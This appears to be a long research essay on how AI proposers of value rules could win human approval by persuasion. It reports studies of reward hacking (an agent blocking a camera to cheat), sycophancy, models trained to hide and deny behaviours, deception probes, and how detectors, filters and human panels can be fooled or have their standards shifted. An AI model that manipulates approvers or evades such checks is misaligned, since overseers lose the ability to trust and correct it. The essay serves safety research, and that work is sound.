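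The third task was a simple game in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. Using the original researchers' released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that one version of the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

In that comparison, MONA's overseer had perfect foresight. When Heath replaced it with one that learned from examples, the best agent still didn't cheat, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9%. His training runs had at most 3,072 steps, while the original ones had about a million, so the agents may have learned too little. The pilot is weak evidence about how MONA would work with fallible approvers.

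MONA can also fail if approval depends on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed model make the decision and used the result as the approval for the rewritten text. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed model responded to it. Similarly, even if developers separate the drafter from the explainer, a drafter rewarded for votes could learn to word its clauses so that an independent AI explainer describes them favourably.

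Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer foresight to the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. The two approaches may be compatible for value proposals if the simulation covers only how an assistant behaves under the clause. If the simulation also covered later rounds of voting, the proposer would again gain from preparing the panel for those votes.

Within a single proposal, MONA does nothing to stop persuasion. The clause and its explanation form one step, and the proposer is rewarded when that step is approved. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make a human rater expect good results, and they list sycophancy among the problems MONA can't solve. The story about the user in a suicidal crisis wins votes in the same round the panel reads it. MONA also removes only the reward for drawing out the panel's objections, so if the panel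 volunteers them, the proposer can still use them to write a more persuasive explanation next time.

The researchers suggest making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately. The panel could approve the clause sentence by sentence, but then it might miss what the whole clause leaves out.

MONA also has a drawback, in that the system won't learn even excellent plans if the overseer can't foresee their merits. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm. The drawback is smaller for value proposals, since a panel shouldn't approve a clause whose merits it can't understand.

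### Leaving out changes in the approver

To remove the reward for persuasion within a single proposal, a developer could ignore any approval that the proposer gains by changing the panel members' views. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a general method for this. It calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for. The system then earns reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part.

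In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

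For value proposals, the delicate part is the panel's state of mind, *s*. With *d* for the draft and *e* for its explanation, as before, the path-specific score would replace *A*(*d*, *s*(*e*)) with

*A*(*d*, *s*(*e*₀)),

where *e*₀ is a default explanation that the proposer can't change. A frightening story in *e* no longer raises the score. The developer could estimate the score by showing some panel members only the default explanation and rewarding the proposer for their ratings alone. Another option is to model the panel's preferences before drafting begins and keep the model fixed, which closely resembles fidelity scoring.

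But an explanation that informs the panel also works by changing its state of mind. If the proposer points out a group of users nobody had considered, it gets no more reward than if it had said nothing. The method therefore needs someone else to inform the panel. The clause itself also affects its readers, since a phrase like "protective pause" may reassure them whatever the explanation says. To remove that effect too, the developer would have to calculate how people would rate a clause if reading it hadn't changed them. The paper shows that when effects occur over several steps, experiments generally can't measure such quantities, so developers need simulations or further assumptions.

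The experiment on the path-specific objective used simulated content recommenders, which earned a reward whenever a user clicked on an article. Users were assumed to become more interested in the topics they saw, so a recommender could gain clicks by making their tastes more predictable. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Removing the incentive prevents harm only if the panel's views are stable enough to withstand unintended influence. This is a strong assumption for a panel whose values change over many rounds of drafting.

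### When developers select the proposers

One objection to all these designs is that proposers are still optimised for human approval outside the design itself. Most commercial language models have already learned from human ratings before anyone uses them as proposers, and developers will keep the proposers whose drafts are approved.

Removing the reward for persuasion stops *P* from rising further, but the proposer keeps the habits it learned in earlier training. Liang and colleagues measured how much Llama 3's answers shifted with users' stated preferences, a form of sycophancy. The score was 0.685 before their training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after hindsight training. Hindsight training therefore removed only a little of the existing sycophancy, though the training covered only shopping. The MONA paper includes a related caveat that a model whose developers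 have given it a "character" may pursue strategies that its later training doesn't reward.

Developers can add to this by selecting among proposers, even if no proposer is ever trained on a vote. Suppose a developer trains ten proposers by fidelity and keeps the one whose drafts the panel approves most, which is best-of-n selection with n = 10. If the proposers' average quality and persuasiveness vary independently and equally, and the developer observes enough votes to average out chance, the winner is expected to be 1.54/√2 = 1.09 standard deviations above the mean on both. If the developer repeats this for five generations, starting each from the last winner, and each generation varies as much as the first, persuasiveness rises by about 5.4 standard deviations.

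Quality rises equally in this example, and this kind of selection is much weaker than training on votes. Choosing one proposer in ten makes any given proposer at most ten times as likely to be used, whereas training can make a rare style of explanation the usual one. Proposers trained in the same way probably also differ less than individual drafts do. The objection is therefore a reason to expect the pressure to return slowly, but it doesn't show that these designs would achieve nothing.

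A developer could slow it further by choosing proposers with the same score it uses to train them. In the recommender simulation, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt periodically replaced the worst systems with the best, as ranked by the path-specific score. A developer could compare proposers on fresh recorded judgements or hindsight ratings, and let an outside body keep the pass rates. But a developer that needs a clause approved will notice when its proposer keeps losing votes, even if nobody shows it the figures. If it then replaces the proposer, the old one's drafts should count towards any limit on attempts, just as discarded drafts do.

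## Testing whether a draft was optimised to persuade

The pressure to persuade can return when developers choose among proposers, so a panel needs to check the drafts it receives. A high approval rating doesn't show whether a draft was optimised to persuade, because a clear and honest explanation also raises approval. If the override clause wins 55% of the votes with a dry explanation and 70% with a new one, the panel needs to know whether the extra 15 points would remain if the voters understood the clause better.

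To test for persuasion, a tester should compare ratings from reviewers who fully understand the draft with ratings from a new panel that reads the same explanation as the original voters. Comparing the reviewers with the original vote would overstate the effect, because a selected draft usually does worse the next time even if it misled nobody. In the earlier example where quality and persuasion were independent, the most approved of a thousand drafts had an expected rating of 4.86, made up of 2.16 for quality, 2.16 for persuasion and 0.54 for luck. The new panel would rate it 4.32 on average, and the reviewers would rate it 2.16. Only the drop from 4.32 to 2.16 comes from persuasion.

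### A protocol for the override clause

A developer could test the clause on people similar to the panel's members before the real vote. Suppose the developer randomly assigns 800 volunteers to four groups of 200. Two groups read the original clause and two read a neutral rewording. In each pair, one group also reads the proposer's explanation.

The rewording should come from an independent writer who has seen neither the explanation nor any votes. The rewording might change the rule as well as the tone, so a model should first apply both versions to several hundred cases. The versions are close enough if the model's answers differ between them about as often as they differ between two runs of the same version. Any reliable difference in approval can then be attributed to *P*. With 200 people per group, a gap between 70% and 55% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it would be convincing,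 but a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

A rewording can also put people off, as some official ballot questions do. Two independent rewordings would guard against this. If both get about 55%, the original wording is probably adding support. If they get very different results, at least one isn't neutral.

Comparing the groups with and without the explanation shows how many votes the explanation wins, but not how it wins them. To find out, the developer could ask everyone to predict what the assistant would do in twenty set cases, such as the woman's request to cancel her check-ups, a crash diet and an angry resignation letter. It would mark the predictions by running a model trained on the clause through the same cases. Three imaginary explanations could win equally many votes and still differ in what they teach:

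| Explanation | Approval | Correct predictions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 12 |
| A | 70% | 17 |
| B | 70% | 12 |
| C | 70% | 9 |

People probably voted for Explanation A because it informed them. Explanation C misled its readers, perhaps by describing only a user in a suicidal crisis, so that they assumed the assistant would never delay an ordinary request. Only a longer review could show whether Explanation B frightened its readers or gave them a good moral reason (for example, that some decisions can't be undone) that has no bearing on what the assistant will do.

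Predictions also expose vagueness. The split panel approved of an assistant that would "support what the user truly wants", but half of its members would wrongly predict how it handles the woman's request. The developer has to keep the cases secret and replace them for each new draft, or the proposer could learn to explain only those twenty cases.

For the longer review, a second group would study the clause for a week, with access to critics and to the model's behaviour in many cases. Wen and colleagues used reading questions whose answers were settled in a similar way, by three to five people working without a time limit. With value proposals, however, experts may disagree with the panel because they hold different values, not because they understand more. Doctors, for example, might want a more protective assistant than patients do. Some reviewers should therefore come from the same population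 as the panel.

Asking voters how sure they are cannot replace this review, because training the question-answering models on approval led more evaluators to accept wrong answers with complete confidence.

The developer could also plant drafts with known flaws among the real ones. One might let the assistant delay a request indefinitely, and another might drop the requirement to tell the user about a delay. The share of planted drafts that the panel accepts is an estimate of its false approval rate. A precise estimate needs many planted drafts. If the panel accepts 3 out of 10, the true rate could be from 7% to 65%, while 30 out of 100 narrows the range to between 21% and 40%.

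The planted drafts also need explanations as good as those for the real drafts. If the developer spends ten minutes explaining a planted draft but picks the real draft's explanation from a thousand candidates, the panel will recognise the planted flaws more easily and its false approval rate will look too low. The developer should tell the panel beforehand that some drafts are tests and will never take effect. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, so the developer should plant drafts in every session, including those with binding votes.

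### Classifiers for persuasion techniques

Tests on people are slow, and software that recognised persuasion in the text itself would be much cheaper. Computational linguists have worked on such software for years, mainly to study propaganda. For Task 3 of SemEval-2023, a competition in which teams test their systems on shared data, annotators marked 23 persuasion techniques in about 1,700 news articles in six languages. Later competitions added more languages, and one in 2025 used a list of 25 techniques on parliamentary debates and social media posts.

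*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) applied the longer list to Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian social media posts. Annotators marked at least one technique in roughly half of all sentences. Five language models then classified each sentence by which of six broad strategies it used, such as distraction or manipulative wording. The best F1 score was 0.40. F1 combines the share of instances a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, so a model with 40% on both would score 0.40. Most of the models were small and from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

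The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each language to recognise individual techniques. These classifiers did reasonably well on loaded language in Polish (0.59), but for vagueness they scored 0.08 in Bulgarian and zero in Polish and Russian. Only 45 test sentences contained vagueness, but human annotators also found it difficult to recognise. Piskorski and colleagues explain that the annotators had to notice a lack of clarity rather than the presence of something persuasive. Such a classifier would probably miss the clause that united the split panel.

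It would also flag much that is harmless in a value proposal. One of the 25 techniques is "appeal to values", which an honest explanation of the override clause can hardly avoid. Appeals to fear and pity are also on the list. An explanation that describes both the user in crisis and the woman with her check-ups might get two flags, while one that leaves her out gets one. A developer who kept the explanation with the fewest flags would keep the more misleading one.

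The labels might be more useful for comparing groups of explanations. If a classifier finds appeals to fear in 10% of the base drafter's explanations and in 40% of the selected ones, selection probably favours such appeals, even if many individual labels are wrong.

Language models can also look for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) tested six models as detectors on about 5,000 examples from earlier datasets. In one kind of example, a model writes a recommendation letter that is scored partly on its number of positive words, and fills it with superlatives. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen case of hacking a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean case 96.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

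These detectors read the task along with the answer. For value proposals, the equivalent of the task is the draft's history. A detector given only the phrase "support the user's deeper goals" would have little basis for flagging it. If it was also given the panel's rejection of "decline or delay" as paternalistic, it could detect that the revision left the assistant just as free to refuse. But Quan and colleagues found that the four strongest detectors with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of models using tools, so a long drafting history might also be harder to judge. Their examples are also known cases of hacking, and the study did not measure whether any outputs had won human approval by misleading people.

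### Evaluations of attempts to persuade

Another approach tests whether a model tries to persuade, even if it fails. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) instructed models to convince a simulated user of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence. The user began by disagreeing, and another model labelled whether each message was an attempt to persuade. These labels matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time.

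All the models tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. GPT-4o also did so for 59 of 100 clearly harmful statements, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. A developer may therefore learn little from its usual safety tests about what a proposer will argue for.

The label is of little use for value proposals. Kowal and colleagues apply it to any content that appears to be aimed at shaping someone's beliefs, which includes every explanation that recommends a draft. A panel would need to know how strongly an explanation was meant to persuade, and the evaluator couldn't make fine distinctions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at one of two levels, the evaluator identified the level 86% of the time. With a hundred levels, it was right 2% of the time and kept choosing the same few numbers, such as 85.

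A developer could adapt the test by asking the proposer for a neutral description of the override clause and counting how often it argues for the clause anyway. This would come closer to measuring persuasion learned from approval, since the proposer would not have been told to persuade. Kowal and colleagues warn that obeying an instruction to persuade differs from persuading people covertly.

### Auditing the proposer

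An audit looks for hidden tendencies in a model by questioning it at length or examining its internal workings. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well audits work. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, and then trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

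The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. In that tool, a second model wrote many text openings, and the model under investigation completed them without the usual chat format. The investigator succeeded in 53.2% of runs with a similar tool, based on a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, which made the model under investigation write the user's next message instead of its own.

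Some of the behaviours resemble those that training on approval might produce. The investigator reliably found flattery by talking to the models, because it showed in their ordinary answers. With conversation alone, it recognised deference to users in only 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of long test conversations. A proposer that gives in to a panel's mistaken objections might also seem normal until someone follows it through several rounds of revision.

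The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but helped much less with models trained on examples of it. A proposer trained on votes also learns from examples, so its habits may be among the harder ones to find. However, it has not been trained to deny them, which may make them easier to detect.

The investigator always ended with ten guesses, and every model in the benchmark had something to find. An audit of a harmless proposer could also produce ten guesses, and the developer would have to follow up each one, for instance by checking whether the proposer really leaves out users who would object.

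An audit can also miss a misleading explanation that best-of-n selection picked from a harmless base drafter's outputs, because the model has no hidden objective to find.

### Probes of a model's internal state

Probes are meant to detect deception from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading or writing. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen to separate honest examples from deceptive ones. If a model represents its explanation of the override clause as misleading, a probe might detect this even though the text seems honest.

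Probes have worked very well on deception that researchers planted. In 2024, a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues detected flawed programs from a model trained to write them whenever a certain trigger appeared, with an AUROC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues adapted the method for their own programming model, which had learned to mislead evaluators through training on a reward that imitated the evaluators' approval. They replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best result was little better than guessing.

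One possible reason is that the model didn't know its programs were wrong. Chandna and colleagues found that some of the problems it received were incomplete, and a model can write a faulty solution to such a problem without representing it as faulty. The same could happen with value proposals if, by chance, the base drafter leaves out the woman with the check-ups.

Probes can also fail after training that never optimised against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result by Taufeeque and colleagues, who tested deception probes on four models after reinforcement learning of this kind. On unfamiliar kinds of material, the average AUROC was 0.376, which is worse than guessing. One possible interpretation is that the models had learned to hide what they knew.

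The paper argues that such probes may never have measured truth. Researchers often train them on examples in which a model is instructed to answer correctly and does. A probe that tracks the answer the model is supposed to give fits these examples as well as one that tracks truth. The two kinds of probe give different results only when the model has a reason to say something false. In one test, two probes that were both perfect on ordinary examples had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive ones. Similarly, a developer who trained a probe only on honest explanations that panels liked couldn't tell whether it had learned to recognise honesty or popularity. The training examples would also have to include honest explanations that panels disliked and false ones that they liked.

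*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes having a model play harmful and harmless characters, finding the main ways its activations differ, and training probes on those differences alone. The probes for deception and sycophancy transferred better to new datasets than probes trained on all the activations. Sycophancy is closer to persuasion learned from approval than a planted trigger is, so these probes are worth trying on proposers. A fair trial would use explanations that had already misled people in the prediction test.

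### Records of how many drafts were tried

A panel cannot tell from the text or the model how many other drafts the winner beat, so it needs a record of every draft the developer generated, the instructions that produced it, and the score it received. The developer could leave failed drafts out of the record, so the drafting should be done on a computer that someone else controls. If it isn't, a tester could rerun the base drafter with the recorded instructions. If the new drafts are much less appealing than the recorded ones, the record is probably incomplete.

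A complete record also lets a tester detect selective omission. Suppose the developer has selected explanations for 30 clauses, and half of the base drafter's explanations mention users who would object. A single selected explanation that omits them proves nothing, since half of the unselected ones omit them too. But if only 5 of the 30 selected explanations mention them, the selection process must be favouring omission or something that goes with it, such as brevity, because chance would produce five or fewer only about once in 6,000 times. The tester can establish this without deciding whether any single explanation is manipulative.

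### Using a detector as a filter

Suppose a developer uses a detector to remove manipulative drafts before choosing the most approved one. Of 100 drafts, 10 are manipulative. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it removes 9 manipulative drafts and 4 or 5 honest ones, which leaves about 1 manipulative draft among 86. If the developer picked one of those at random, the risk of a manipulative draft would be just over 1%, compared with 10% without the detector.

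Choosing by approval removes most of this benefit. If every manipulative draft is more popular than every honest one, a manipulative draft wins whenever at least one gets past the detector. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of this is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

The detector would have to catch 99.5% of manipulative drafts to reduce the chance of missing at least one to 5%. A longer search increases this chance. With 1,000 drafts, 100 of them manipulative, it exceeds 99.9% unless the detector improves.

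Real detectors may do worse than the one in this example. Quan and colleagues measured false alarm rates from 2.2% to 35.3%, and at the highest rate the developer would lose 32 of its 90 honest drafts. The four strongest models also caught a smaller share of the hacking in long tool-use records than in other material, by about 25 to 28 percentage points. If the detector in the example caught 65% of manipulative drafts instead of 90%, the chance that one would get through and win would rise from 65% to 99%. The drafts it missed would probably be the subtlest, which panel members would also find hard to recognise.

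The developer would do better to choose the most approved draft first, run the detector on that draft alone, and stop if the detector flags it. A manipulative draft would then get through only 10% of the time. But if the developer responded to each flag by testing the next most approved draft, the chance would return to 65%, because this is equivalent to filtering all 100 drafts at the start. After a flag, the developer has to find out why manipulative drafts are winning and change the drafting process before trying again.

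The tests on people have the same weakness. If the developer discards every explanation that fails the prediction test and submits another, it will eventually find one that passes by luck or by covering the cases the test uses. The developer could still use the prediction test freely while improving the clause if someone else kept a separate set of cases and used them only once, on the final draft.

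## When the drafts change the standards of the people who approve them

Comparing a panel's vote with its considered judgement is a useful test only if the drafts haven't changed that judgement. People who read dozens of drafts about overriding users may come to want different things from an assistant. The latest draft can then pass a prediction test and a week of study, even though the same people would have rejected it before reading any drafts.

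A panel's approval is evidence that a draft is good only if the panel's standards do not come from the drafts. Suppose a proposer could get a panel to accept any version of the override clause, from strict obedience to refusal at will. The panel would then approve whichever version it was given, good or bad, so its approval would carry no information about the version's quality.

The persuasion component, *P*, does not measure this problem, because approvers whose standards have changed may understand the draft perfectly. Instead, *V* now has two values, one by the panel's original standard and one by its present standard.

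### A model of moving standards

Suppose again that versions of the override clause lie on a line from 0 (the assistant always obeys) to 10 (it may refuse anything it judges harmful). A panel accepts any draft within 2 points of its standard, and its standard then moves a tenth of the way towards the accepted draft.

A panel that starts at 0 refuses a draft at 10. But it accepts a draft at 2, which moves its standard to 0.2, and then a draft at 2.2, which moves it to 0.4. After 40 drafts, each placed 2 points ahead, the standard is 8. If the proposer then resubmits the draft at 10, the panel accepts it sincerely, without having misunderstood anything. A limit on resubmissions wouldn't prevent this, because the panel accepts every draft in between.

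The number of drafts needed is

(target − tolerance − starting standard) / (tolerance × share moved),

which here is (10 − 2 − 0) / (2 × 0.1) = 40. A panel that accepts only drafts within 1 point of its standard holds out for 90 drafts, so strictness delays the result without preventing it. Romer and Rosenthal's model of agenda setting has no such drift, because the voter's ideal point never moves.

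The proposer can shift the panel's standard without planning to. Suppose the base drafter's versions follow a bell curve centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the panel reads them in random order. Most of the versions within 2 points of the panel's standard lie above it, because the drafter writes more of those. Each accepted draft raises the standard by about 0.05 on average at first and by less later, but the standard still reaches 8 after roughly 300 accepted drafts. If the versions were spread evenly around the panel's standard, 40 of them would typically move it by less than a point in either direction.

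Forgetting works against the drift. The changes of opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up would have shrunk by about 4% to 8% a week if they had faded at a constant rate. If the panel's standard slips back towards 0 at this rate and the proposer submits one draft a week, the standard levels off between 2 and 4.5, and the draft at 10 never passes. With one draft a day, it passes after about 50 days. Real forgetting may be less regular, but the calculation suggests that the spacing of drafts matters as much as their number.

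### Experiments on opinions and moral judgement

Experiments can test whether people's standards move like this. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The rest had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set it up to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

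Both versions of the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant and took only 11.5% wholly from it. Even people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post wrote more in line with the assistant's view. The slant was present from the first sentence and did not grow. Jakesch and colleagues regard this as a sign that new arguments weren't the whole cause. People may also have inferred their opinions from what they had just written. If so, a panel that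 uses an AI system to write up its objections to the override clause could shift its own standard in the process.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a later study, found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with. But the assistant chose which ideas they saw. Similarly, the panel accepts only drafts close to its standard, while the proposer chooses where within that range they fall. The study describes its evidence as not strictly causal.

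Participants in the 2023 experiment seldom noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose opinion it supported found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it contradicted. About a third of the people it supported thought it had influenced their argument, and about a fifth of those it contradicted did.

Moral judgements can shift as well. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then gave people one of these answers to read before one of two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them either by switching it to a track where it will kill one person or by pushing a stranger off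 a bridge to stop it, depending on the version.

The advice shifted judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the people who changed their judgements can't all have moved towards the right answer. Labelling the advice as ChatGPT's instead of a human moral adviser's made little difference, so a notice that an AI system wrote the override clause probably wouldn't protect a panel.

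Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements they imagined making without it also depended on which advice they had read. They had adopted the chatbot's arbitrary position as their own. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice, so the effect on less attentive readers may differ.

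Some judgements are harder to influence than others. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. The advice had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. People who feared being wrong were more easily influenced, but trust in AI made no difference. Choosing panel members who distrust AI might therefore do little to reduce its influence.

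Each experiment lasted a single session, and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations is modest. Neither Jakesch and colleagues nor Krügel and colleagues measured whether the shift lasted, and none of their participants read 40 drafts in a row, so the steady accumulation in the calculation above is still an assumption. Groups that used the Habermas Machine also changed their positions within a session.

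Approvers may also have been exposed to AI before they see the first draft. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT receives about a billion user messages a day and warns that any moral leaning in the system could affect society's morality. The proposer's underlying model may therefore have already influenced some approvers' standards.

### Eight definitions of alignment

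If an AI system can change what people want, its developer has to decide which of their wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly. By next year she would approve of the change, even though it would horrify her today.

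Their framework adds one element to the usual mathematics of sequential decisions. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a cognitive state *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action *a* can change both. The total reward is

Σ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁),

where *R*_θ is the reward as a person in state *θ* would judge it. The same action can therefore get different scores from the same person before and after the AI has influenced her. For value proposals, *θ* is the panel's standard and each action is the submission of a draft.

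The formula is incomplete until someone says which *θ* to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| Definition | Whose standard scores the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at each moment | It pays to move people to a standard that is easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Any influence pays if the person ends up content |
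| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | It can lock in that standard, or even lead the person away from it |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the AI | It gives up improvements that the AI could bring, and some influence still pays |
| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at each moment, provided the AI leaves its natural development unchanged | It may allow little except inaction |
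| Myopic reward | The present standard, for one step only | Influence that pays immediately remains, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One standard that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could reach | It often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward scores each moment by what the person thinks at that moment, so it can favour changing what they think. Suppose a recommender could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first conspiracy video at −100, but watching it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. His total rating is positive from the third video onwards, so the best policy under real-time reward is always to show him the videos. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible standards who can't return to the original one. If the best long-run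 average reward after the change exceeds the best available without it, real-time reward favours changing the person whenever the AI plans far enough ahead.

Final reward is worse because it doesn't even count Bob's first objection. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human ratings closest to final reward, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

Initial reward, much like fidelity scoring, judges the AI by a standard that the developer has already recorded, so the AI can't change it. This doesn't remove the problem, though. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one, and turns him back into one if he changes his mind. Initial reward can also push people away from their recorded standard. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be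 a poet, but if an AI serving that initial ambition made him one, he would hate it and wish the AI hadn't.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon removes influence that takes many steps, such as the 40-draft sequence. But it can also encourage influence whose harms are delayed. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses readers' trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

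ParetoUD allows influence only if the AI's behaviour is at least as good as inaction by every reachable standard. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better by one standard without becoming worse by another. Suppose the panel could end up anywhere from 0 to 8 on the override scale, the current rule is at 2, and people judge a rule by its distance from their standard. Someone at 0 would reject any rule above 2, and someone at 8 would reject any rule below 2, so the current rule has to stay. If the current rule were at 9, everyone would accept any rule from 7 to 9, and ParetoUD would choose one between 7 and 8.

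Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight definitions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They base this on small constructed examples, and they don't prove that no better definition exists. Their framework also can't directly express people's preferences about how their own preferences change. They point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of changing selves, so an AI system might too.

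They observe that Bob's case has the same mathematical structure as cases where most people would welcome the influence, so no formula of this kind can separate the two on its own. The numbers would be the same if the videos had taught him to appreciate something worthwhile that he had dismissed. Distinguishing them requires a view about which changes are legitimate.

### Looking for a standard that no draft has shaped

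Privileged reward would solve the problem if someone could identify the right standard. An obvious candidate is what the panel would want if it were well informed, which is how *V* is defined. Philosophers have long debated similar proposals, called full-information accounts, under which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts.

Richard Brandt's version defines the good by the desires that survive when people represent the relevant facts to themselves "repeatedly and vividly". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same facts can be presented in different ways, and that the presentation affects what people then want. A panel could spend a week watching films about users in crisis and reading case notes about people like the woman with the check-ups, or it could read the case notes about users in crisis and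 watch films about the others. The facts would be the same either way. If the panel rated the override clause at 7 after one week and 4 after the other, there would be no more reason to treat one figure as *V* than the other.

This makes *V* and *P* harder to separate, since the approval that survives full understanding depends on how people reached that understanding. A developer can still have several groups study the same facts in different forms and orders. A clause that every group rates 6 or 7 is fairly safe. If the ratings range from 4 to 7, the developer should report the range.

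Loeb (1995) doubts that the desires information produces are improvements. Full-information theories ask what a person would come to want after exposure to the facts, and he objects that a fact can cause a desire without being a good reason for it. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article about using idealised versions of people to guide AI, knows that addiction would make him think heroin an excellent idea, but doesn't regard this as a reason for anyone to give it to him.

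In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) questions whether a fully informed adviser is possible. Choosing between some lives means choosing what kind of person to become. To appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity, the adviser would need the sensibilities of both. In a review, Norlin (1995) compares such an adviser to a chameleon, with no personality of its own from which to prefer either life. Norlin replies that the argument affects only accounts that require the adviser to know all the facts, and that an account requiring only what a person can take in might survive. *V* requires only a well-informed judgement, so it may escape Rosati's objection, but Velleman's objection applies even to a week of study.

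Rosati also argues that a person may not care what her fully informed self wants, and may not recognise that self as her own. A panel that starts at 0 on the override scale and will reach 8 after 40 drafts could say the same of its later self. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what kind of person to be already help motivate them. On that view, the panel at 0 can use those ideals to judge the later panel. If its members want to become more protective of people in crisis, the change is partly their own aim.

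In a related dispute in economics, *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* criticises the idea that people have stable underlying preferences that framing merely distorts, because psychology can explain people's choices without them. If this criticism is right, there may be no original standard on overriding users for a developer to recover, only the answers people give in different circumstances. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends the informed-preference approach against this and other objections. Even if there is no original standard, a developer can still ask how a panel got from one view to another.

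### Judging the process of change

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines adaptive preferences, which are preferences that adjust to what is available. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If people want less because they can get less, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the arrangement is good. Likewise, a panel that sees only drafts that let the assistant refuse may stop wanting an obedient assistant because no draft offers one.

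Elster contrasts this with learning, which doesn't normally reverse when the old options return. If the fox decides the grapes are sweet once someone lowers the branch, it had not learned that they were sour. A developer could test for this by putting an obedient version of the clause back on the ballot after 40 drafts. If members return to it immediately, their acceptance of the other versions was probably resignation.

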